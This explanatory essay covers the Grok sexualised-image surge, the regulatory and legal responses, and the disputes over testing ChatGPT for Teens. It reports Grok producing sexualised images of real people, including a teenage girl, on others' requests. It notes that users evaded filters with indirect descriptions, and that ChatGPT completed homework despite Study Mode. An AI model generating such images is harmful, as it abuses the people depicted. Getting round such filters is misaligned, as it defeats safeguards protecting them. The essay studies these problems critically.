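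All three analyses used AI to sort the pictures and checked some by hand. The shares differ mostly because the definitions differ. The Center for Countering Digital Hate has been in a legal fight with Musk since he sued it in 2023, but the newspaper still found a very large number using a more cautious definition. Grok posted about 312,000 images of all kinds in the nine days before 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. In the next nine days it posted 14 times as many.

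The Center found 101 sexualised images of apparent children in its sample and scaled this up to 23,338. With so few cases, sampling error alone means the true number could easily be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Bouchaud found 30 images of young girls in minimal clothing in a sample of similar size, though from different days. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, calls the 23,000 images child sexual abuse material, but the Center did not. Its definition included swimwear, so some of the images may have been legal, and its researchers took steps to avoid viewing illegal ones.

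The Center did not analyse the prompts either, so it could not say how many people had consented. Bouchaud has better evidence on consent. More than 95% of the posts that called on Grok were replies, nearly all under someone else's post. In one case, a teenage girl posted a picture of herself with a harmless request. Other users then asked Grok to put her in a bikini and in degrading scenes, and it produced every picture they asked for.

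### The company's response

Musk first reacted publicly on 2 January with a laughing emoji, according to Harrison Dupré's *Is Grok Still Being Used to Create Nonconsensual Sexual Images* (2026). The next day he wrote that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. X limited image editing to paying users on about 9 January. On 14 January it announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

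These steps had some effect. In AI Forensics' follow-up study, *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), the share of images showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. A large company with a prompt-based system can evidently reduce this abuse within days, using measures that Ding and Suresh found useless against nudifying programs. xAI's engineers presumably could have taken these measures before Christmas. Vergnolle notes that internal documents suggest Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

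But the restrictions did not at first cover Grok's own app and website, which went on producing explicit pictures. By June, researchers told Wired that the filters had reduced the undressing of real people, although sexual deepfakes of famous women were still on the service (IBTimes UK, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*). Users were getting round the filters with indirect descriptions. In September the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which had defended message scanning against the cryptographers, found that Grok was still generating banned content (Hutchinson, *X continues to host CSAM content*, 2026). Reuters found that Grok made sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented (The News International, *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*, 2026).

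### Regulators and courts

Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok within two weeks of the surge, and authorities in France, Britain and California opened investigations, most of which have moved slowly.

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened its investigation into X on 12 January. The case was still open on 14 October, when Ofcom last updated *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom has narrowed the case to X's duties over illegal content and promises another update this year. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It cannot investigate the separate Grok service for making illegal images, because the Online Safety Act does not cover a chatbot that produces a picture in a private conversation (Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*).

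EU law has a similar gap. The Digital Services Act applies to X but not to Grok's own app. The Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services every year, and Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports assessed Grok. She argues that X should have included Grok because it is part of X or a related system. One of the reports classed the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item". The European Commission has not yet decided its case.

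The EU also banned AI nudification tools, starting in the first week of December 2026. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new ban or only needed to enforce its existing laws. But the ban applies to the single-purpose programs that Ding and Suresh described, which no platform's risk report would cover.

Minnesota had banned nudify apps from 1 August, with fines of up to $500,000. xAI sued, and Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, thought the company had a good case. He condemned the apps and Grok, but called the law far too broad and clearly at odds with the constitutional protection of speech. A court nevertheless refused to block the law, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). The ruling does not settle Masnick's larger question of whether a legislature can describe an undressing tool precisely enough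 to spare ordinary picture editors. Both lawyers and engineers would have to help draft such a description.

Women have also sued xAI. In a proposed class action in California, the judge let the plaintiffs use pseudonyms over xAI's objection because their fear of retaliation was reasonable (Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*). A survivor of child sexual abuse alleges that Grok used photographs of her to produce new illegal images. Musk denies knowing of any naked images of children made by Grok (Robins-Early (2026), in *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos*). In July xAI sued one of its users for making sexual images of adults and children, which fits Musk's position that the user is to blame.

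On 23 November the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, the Musk company that now owns xAI. Both allege that the companies misled consumers about Grok's safeguards. Oregon also alleges that offering the tool with such poor safeguards was itself unlawful (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). Neither court has ruled.

One of the newest cases shows how much the definition of a sexual image matters. Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, sued xAI on 18 November over pictures that put her in lingerie and removed her hijab. She says that removing the hijab was part of the attack because it targeted her religion. AI Forensics had made the same point in January, when it criticised laws that cover only "sexually explicit" images. Most classifiers and most engineers would not flag a picture of a woman's hair. Al-Khatahtbeh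 also alleges that when she reported the images, X hid them from her but left them visible to everyone else (Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026)).

### Who may test for abuse images

Red-teaming a model before its release is an obvious way to prevent such pictures, but it can be a crime when the pictures are of children. British law makes it an offence to make an indecent picture of a child, including a computer-made one. When xAI released Grok Imagine, American federal law had no general exception for testers either. If an engineer got past a model's safeguards, the image showing that they had failed could itself be illegal.

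Builders therefore test indirectly. They can check whether a model draws children and whether it draws naked adults, and assume that a model that can do both could combine them. This is a reasonable guess about what the model can do, but it does not show which prompts would get past the filters.

Outside researchers have the same difficulty. In 2023 David Thiel of Stanford University searched LAION-5B, a list of billions of online images that developers had used to train image generators. He compared hashes instead of looking at the pictures, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which may handle such material, helped confirm more than 1,000 abuse images. AI Forensics passed suspicious material from Grok to French regulators and a French hotline. The Internet Watch Foundation, whose analysts work under an agreement with British police and prosecutors, was able to report that people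 had used Grok's app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13 (Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*).

In November 2025 the British government announced an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise both AI developers and child-protection organisations to test AI models. The testers could legally check whether a model produces child abuse images, and could also test its safeguards against extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. The government planned to consult experts on keeping the material secure and protecting the testers' wellbeing.

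Exempting only named testers makes more sense than exempting everyone, since an offender could otherwise claim to be doing research. After the announcement, Parliament still had to pass the bill and ministers then had to choose the testers before anyone could test. The NSPCC, a children's charity, welcomed the plan but wanted testing to be compulsory. Its objection is strong, because a company that neglects safety is the least likely to invite testers in.

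However, the law on child abuse images explains little of what went wrong with Grok. Most of the pictures showed adults, and a company may lawfully test an undressing feature on photographs of staff who consent. AI Forensics also found that plain requests were enough to produce the images.

### The split over the Take It Down Act

The main American law on these images predates the Grok surge. President Trump signed the Take It Down Act on 19 May 2025, after the Senate passed it unanimously and the House by 409 votes to 2. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including AI-made ones. It also requires platforms to remove such an image, and known copies of it, within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this requirement, which took effect a year after the signing.

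Some victims had campaigned hard for a deadline for removing such images. Elliston Berry was 14 when a classmate in Texas used AI to make nude pictures of her. Some of the pictures stayed on Snapchat for about nine months, until Senator Ted Cruz's office contacted the company. Berry and her mother saw a deadline as the obvious remedy.

The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which helps victims and had promoted laws against image abuse for more than a decade, supported making publication a crime but opposed the Take It Down Act's removal rules, noting that the Act has no adequate safeguard against false complaints. Platforms risk penalties if they ignore a valid request, but the Act protects them if they remove a lawful picture in good faith, so a cautious company will delete when in doubt. Digital rights groups made the same objection. Trump had given them an example in March 2025, when he told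 Congress that he would use the law himself, saying that nobody was treated worse online.

The Initiative's president, the law professor Mary Anne Franks, also warned that an FTC under the U.S. president's influence might enforce the law against platforms he disliked and spare those of his allies, leaving victims on his allies' platforms without help. The group also found a loophole in the criminal provisions, which exempt people who publish images in which they themselves appear, even though abusive former partners often appear in the videos they publish.

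Berry knew what it was like to wait for a company to act, the Initiative's lawyers knew how people misuse laws, and both can be right. Ding and Suresh also object that takedown rules leave survivors to find and report each picture. Many are unwilling or too exhausted to do so, and the rules don't stop anyone from making another. Hash lists such as StopNCII's can block copies of a picture, but not a new picture of the same woman.

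The Act's definition of an intimate image also excludes much of what Grok produced. It broadly requires nudity or sexual activity, so it does not cover images that show a woman in an ordinary bikini or without her hijab.

Enforcement began with warnings. Newsroom America reported on 20 May 2026 that the FTC had written to a dozen websites, urging them to comply. In September the agency told people, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), to use its complaints site if a platform had not acted within 48 hours. To judge whether Franks's fear was justified, victims' groups would need to know how many complaints the FTC has received about each platform, including X, and what it has done about them.

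## Clinicians and child-safety testers on chatbots, 2025 to 2026

The groups that warned about Grok in August 2025 had no access to the system and could only write to the authorities. Some clinicians who were worried about ChatGPT had more contact with its maker, OpenAI, which in 2025 asked doctors and psychologists to help decide how the chatbot should answer people in distress. Child-safety specialists outside the company then tested ChatGPT, and they and OpenAI disagreed about what the tests showed.

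### How clinical judgement gets into a chatbot

Developers first train a language model on an enormous amount of text, and then train it further towards the kind of answer they want. Clinicians can influence the second stage. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) sets out the process:

1. Staff map the ways in which a kind of conversation could do harm.
2. They measure how often these problems arise, using real conversations and purpose-built tests.
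3. Outside clinicians review the company's definitions and policies.
4. OpenAI trains the model to answer better and changes the product, for example by showing crisis hotlines more widely.
5. Staff measure again.

OpenAI's staff write detailed guides, which the company calls taxonomies, that describe the signs of a problem such as psychosis and what makes an answer good or bad. They use these guides to train the model and to score it.

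More than 170 clinicians took part. Some wrote ideal answers to difficult messages, and others rated different models' answers. They had a larger role than specialists did in most of the projects Díaz and Smith reviewed, but OpenAI's staff had defined the problem before the clinicians checked the definitions.

Clinicians compared the new model's answers with those of an older model, GPT-4o, in each of the three areas the work covered. Separately, a program scored the new model and the previous version of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations.

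| | Users showing possible signs in a week | Fall in bad answers, rated by clinicians | Good answers, marked by program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide or self-harm | 0.15% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

These small percentages represent many people. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users, and 0.15% of that is about 1.35 million.

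In all three areas, bad answers fell more by the program's count than by the clinicians'. On emotional reliance, the program's count showed a 94% drop, from 50% of answers to 3%, while the clinicians found a 42% drop. The two comparisons used different older models, which may explain much of the difference. But a program that marks answers against the company's guide may also give too high a score to a model that the company trained with the same guide.

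The clinicians agreed with each other on whether an answer was good or bad 71% to 77% of the time, which is better than the 50% expected from coin tosses but far from consensus. When clinicians disagree, OpenAI has to choose which view the model will learn. A score of 97% therefore means that the answers fitted OpenAI's guide, which some psychiatrists would have written differently.

OpenAI's choice of areas also mattered. It left out depression, except where it leads to thoughts of suicide, because it considered the most acute cases covered. A few weeks later Common Sense Media (2025), an American non-profit that advises parents on technology, published tests run with a Stanford psychiatry laboratory. The testers found that ChatGPT and three rival chatbots had improved on explicit talk of suicide and self-harm, but still failed to recognise mental health conditions that affect 20% of young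 people. Both findings can be true, because the outside testers looked at conditions OpenAI had not concentrated on.

### The council and "adult mode"

On 14 October 2025 OpenAI also announced an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI to advise it on broader questions, such as what a healthy relationship with a chatbot looks like. Its eight members came from institutions including Harvard, Stanford and Oxford, according to *OpenAI forms AI, well-being council* in Becker's Behavioral Health. By June 2026 OpenAI's page listed six members, none from Stanford or Oxford.

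Some members of OpenAI's expert council on well-being and AI had already helped the company decide which parental controls to build first and how to word its messages to worried parents. Like the councils at Facebook and Twitter, this one could only advise. OpenAI wrote in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), "We remain responsible for the decisions we make".

On the day OpenAI announced its wellness council, Belanger (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included* that it had no suicide prevention expert. The omission was odd because a lawsuit had accused ChatGPT of acting as a teenager's "suicide coach". OpenAI's wider network of clinicians covered crisis intervention, but they were not on the council.

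Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for adults. "We are not the elected moral police of the world," he wrote in defence of the plan.

The best-known account of the views of OpenAI's wellbeing council is a Wall Street Journal report, which The Decoder summarises in *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. When OpenAI briefed the members in January 2026, it had already told them it planned to go ahead with the mode. They unanimously objected that erotic chats could make people emotionally dependent and that minors would find ways to access them. One member, pointing to users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

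The Journal also reported that OpenAI's age-estimation software had at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults. About 100 million minors use ChatGPT each week, so that error rate could have let in as many as 12 million. OpenAI told the newspaper that its system met industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

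Engineers can lower that 12% by requiring stronger signs that a user is an adult, but more adults would then be put in the version for teenagers and have to prove their age to get out. The council's child-development specialists had as much to offer as the engineers on how many minors to let into the adult version to spare adults this trouble.

OpenAI postponed adult mode in early March, saying it wanted to work on other products first and also citing internal concerns and technical problems. On 25 March the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely after objections from staff, advisers and investors (The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026)). A spokesperson confirmed that it was "on hold" (Business Today's *OpenAI shelves erotic chatbot plans indefinitely amid safety fears investor pushback* (2026)). The company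 wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding (Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026)). In September the feature had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests (Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026)).

OpenAI has confirmed the plan, the delay and the hold. The unanimous opposition, the member's remark and the 12% figure come from the Journal's reporting. How much the council achieved is hard to judge, because OpenAI had decided to overrule it and changed course only when employees and investors were also objecting. The members' advice may have carried more weight after a newspaper published it.

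### What OpenAI promised teenagers and their parents

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of instructions, filters and settings that it adds to the ordinary chatbot for users aged 13 to 17. In OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company promised that:

- its software would move people into the teenage version if they gave an age of 13 to 17 or if it estimated that they were under 18
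- Study Mode would guide pupils through homework with questions, and parents could set Study Hours when it would be on by default
- parents who had linked their account to their child's would get alerts "in limited high-risk situations", now including eating disorders
- ChatGPT would not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings

Common Sense Media had meanwhile set up a testing body, the Youth AI Safety Institute. Its staff had tested ChatGPT in July and early August, before the launch, so they repeated the tests afterwards, using more than 4,000 prompts in all. They posed as teenagers on accounts with registered ages from 13 to 17, and also used some adult accounts. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), published on 7 October, rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until it was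 safe.

Some of ChatGPT's protections worked. It refused sexual and romantic roleplay when testers asked for it directly, and it generally gave no instructions for suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. The clinicians who reviewed its answers thought much of the content was sound. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) lists five areas where it failed: alerts to parents, help in a crisis, talking like a friend, Study Mode and age estimation. OpenAI disputed several of these findings and said the tests did not reflect how its safeguards work in practice (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*).

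### The five failures and OpenAI's answers

To test the alerts, the Youth AI Safety Institute linked more than a dozen new accounts to parents' accounts. Testers spent up to an hour per account talking explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and no parent got an alert. Older accounts, on which the testers had discussed these subjects for weeks, produced four alerts. The testers concluded that the alerts depend on an account's history and not on how serious a message is.

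OpenAI replied that accounts have to be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and that much of the testing took place before that time had passed. This would explain why only the older accounts produced alerts. The testers found that some of the new accounts had been linked for longer than three hours, which weakens OpenAI's explanation, but they did not say how many. The company added the delay to its help page only after reading a draft of the findings. Until then, parents who linked accounts on the evening they became worried could not have learned about the delay from that page.

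One of the teenagers the testers invented was a 14-year-old who feared her abusive father would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. The testers counted the missing alert as a failure in her case too, although an alert could have endangered a real girl. Apple dropped a parental alert in 2021 after civil society groups raised this problem. A better design might let a teenager name another adult to be alerted, but that takes a decision away from parents, and lawyers and child-protection workers would probably disagree about it.

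For the crisis tests, three child psychiatrists read 390 mental-health prompts and decided that 201 of them called for a crisis hotline, a professional or another medical resource. Testers then recorded what ChatGPT offered in reply to those 201.

| What the answer contained | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
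| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of these | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent wording, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The fall from 77% to 74% amounts to about six prompts and could easily be chance. The fall in answers naming a hotline amounts to about 20 prompts, which is harder to dismiss. It was steepest for depression, from 63% to 3%, while for suicide and self-harm the share fell from 88% to 77%. The testers acknowledged that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new settings may not be to blame, though the cause makes little difference to a teenager using the chatbot.

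The answers also became about half as long but harder to read, going from roughly a US eighth-grade reading level to a tenth-grade one. Before the launch, nearly every answer to a crisis prompt contained a question, often to check on the teenager's safety, and afterwards only 13% did. Clinicians noticed the missing questions because they use such questions to find out how urgent a case is, whereas a software engineer could easily regard the shorter answers as an improvement.

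The testers found that ChatGPT's approach to friendship had changed little since before the launch. It said its favourite colour was probably deep blue, and it told a teenager whose friends thought the teenager talked to it too much, "You don't have to stop talking to me". This is hard to reconcile with the August promises.

But the testers also objected to ordinary phrases such as "I understand" and "I'm glad our chats are something you enjoy". In October 2025 OpenAI had published a sample good answer with almost the same words, "I'm really glad you enjoy talking with me", before it encouraged the user to seek out real people. That sample was for users in general, and stricter rules for teenagers came later. Still, such phrases may help a frightened 15-year-old keep talking but also lead a lonely one to treat the chatbot as a friend.

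The argument over Study Mode is about its purpose. A pupil can choose "Show me the answer", or leave parent-set Study Hours by deleting a short tag from a message. OpenAI says it intended to let pupils leave Study Hours this way, and that it chose a flexible design after consulting education experts and teenagers. It accurately described Study Hours as a default. But the homework reminders achieved little. When testers asked ChatGPT to complete homework 80 times with Study Mode off, it usually showed a reminder but did the work every time, compared with about 80% of the time before the launch.

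To test age estimation, the testers used accounts registered to 19-year-olds and wrote as young teenagers for seven days. ChatGPT acknowledged that the user was 13 but never moved the accounts to the teenage version. OpenAI says its system deliberately relies on several signals and can take up to two weeks, so a seven-day test was too short to show that it never works. OpenAI gives users some extra protection while it decides, but less than in the teenage version. The company accepts a stated age under 18 when someone signs up, so it should explain why the same statement, repeated in conversation for a week, is not enough.

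### Averages and hard cases

Responding to the findings on crisis referrals, OpenAI told Fried that its data, drawn from a far larger sample than the testers' 201 prompts, showed an increase in hotline information displayed to users under 18 in the same period. A rise in the total does not show that more of the teenagers who needed a hotline got one. In the Institute's tests, ChatGPT offered a crisis resource in response to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), though the experts thought none was needed. A chatbot that does this often could show many more hotlines while missing more teenagers in danger.

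Averages drawn from real conversations have the great advantage of measuring what people actually type, but only the company can calculate them, and it first has to find the relevant conversations. OpenAI says that to catch a useful share of these rare conversations it has to accept some false positives. If its software misses teenagers who hint at their distress, the average will leave them out. OpenAI also reported that unsatisfactory answers had fallen by 65% to 80% in recent use, but it did not give the starting rate, so outsiders cannot work out how many remained.

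Targeted tests are repeatable and show whether a protection works in a particular case, but they cannot show how common that case is. Adults in the San Francisco area wrote the Institute's prompts, and real teenagers may put things differently. Three other psychiatrists might also have picked a different 201 prompts. The Institute did not calculate how often its experts agreed, although OpenAI's figures suggest that clinicians differ on perhaps a quarter of answers.

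OpenAI also uses targeted tests, and warns that their error rates do not represent ordinary use. The dispute is over how to judge a product that usually works. The Youth AI Safety Institute expects a chatbot to catch at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures, according to its *How we conduct AI risk assessments*. It does not average its scores, because good homework help would then make up for a missed suicide threat. If the possible consequence is severe, its scale gives a product the worst rating unless the harm is unlikely.

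If 0.15% of ChatGPT's 100 million users under 18 show signs of planning suicide in a given week, the share OpenAI found among users of all ages, that would be 150,000 teenagers. In the Institute's tests after the launch, 12% of the answers to prompts about suicide and self-harm that called for help offered no hotline, professional or medical resource. At that rate, 18,000 teenagers a week would be offered no such resource. Even if ChatGPT met the 95% standard, the number would be 7,500. This is only an illustration, because real conversations run over many messages and may go better or worse than single test prompts, but it shows why OpenAI can point to a large improvement while child psychiatrists remain alarmed.

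The Institute's strict rule also has a drawback, in that it does not account for what teenagers would do without ChatGPT. Defenders of bail scores and the Allegheny tool kept raising the same question about what would happen without those tools. Some teenagers would talk to a parent or a counsellor, some would use a worse chatbot, and some would tell nobody. Neither OpenAI nor the Institute has measured this.

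### Who pays the testers

The Institute opened in May 2026 with a budget of $20 million a year. Its funders include several philanthropists and foundations, but also the AI company Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest (Youth AI Safety Institute, *We're crash-testing AI*). Bruce Reed, a former White House official who runs Common Sense Media's AI work, said that companies have no say in the tests, the results or what the Institute publishes (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute*).

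The October assessment supports him, since the Institute gave its worst rating to a product connected with one of its funders. Claude, made by Anthropic, had earlier received a milder rating of "moderate risk", but funding alone would not explain the difference, because OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic were both paying the Institute. The funding is more worrying in the long run, because a tester that needs the industry's money every year may become reluctant to lose it.

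Common Sense Media and OpenAI have also been political allies. Each had backed a separate measure on children and AI for the California ballot, but on 9 January 2026 they announced a joint one, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which Common Sense Media wrote. According to Common Sense Media (2026), the act would require companies to estimate users' ages, alert parents to signs of self-harm and submit to independent safety audits.

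The alliance spared OpenAI a public fight over a rival measure, and compulsory audits would increase demand for organisations like the Institute. The testers still criticised OpenAI nine months later for its age estimation and parental alerts, two of the protections the joint measure would have required. Reed had said in May that the Institute would provide evidence and leave advocacy to its parent organisation. Asking OpenAI to shut teenagers out of ChatGPT is close to advocacy, though the request followed from the tests.

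Technologists also work on this side of the dispute. Tom Siegel, who headed the Institute by October, used to run safety at Google. *Ex-Google safety chief warns AI could harm children more than social media* (Cai, 2026) reported in September that Siegel's fears were spreading among technology insiders. The Institute's advisers include John Giannandrea, who led AI work at Google and Apple, alongside paediatricians and a former US surgeon general.

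Former insiders know how companies build safeguards and where they cut corners. Siegel told Fried that the August launch "feels much more of a marketing announcement", without the engineering to support it. A child psychiatrist would have less standing to say this. But Siegel was also judging from outside, because the testers used ordinary accounts and could not see how the alerts or the age estimates worked. A former insider may be tempted to sound more certain than the evidence allows, and the Institute gets more attention when it finds serious faults.

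The Youth AI Safety Institute has asked OpenAI for pre-release access to its products, data that would help outsiders design better tests, and the results of its own safety assessments. OpenAI has begun to publish some results for users under 18 alongside its new models. By October it had not published figures for each feature it announced in August, such as how many alerts it sends to parents, how quickly they arrive, or how many teenagers in danger it misses.
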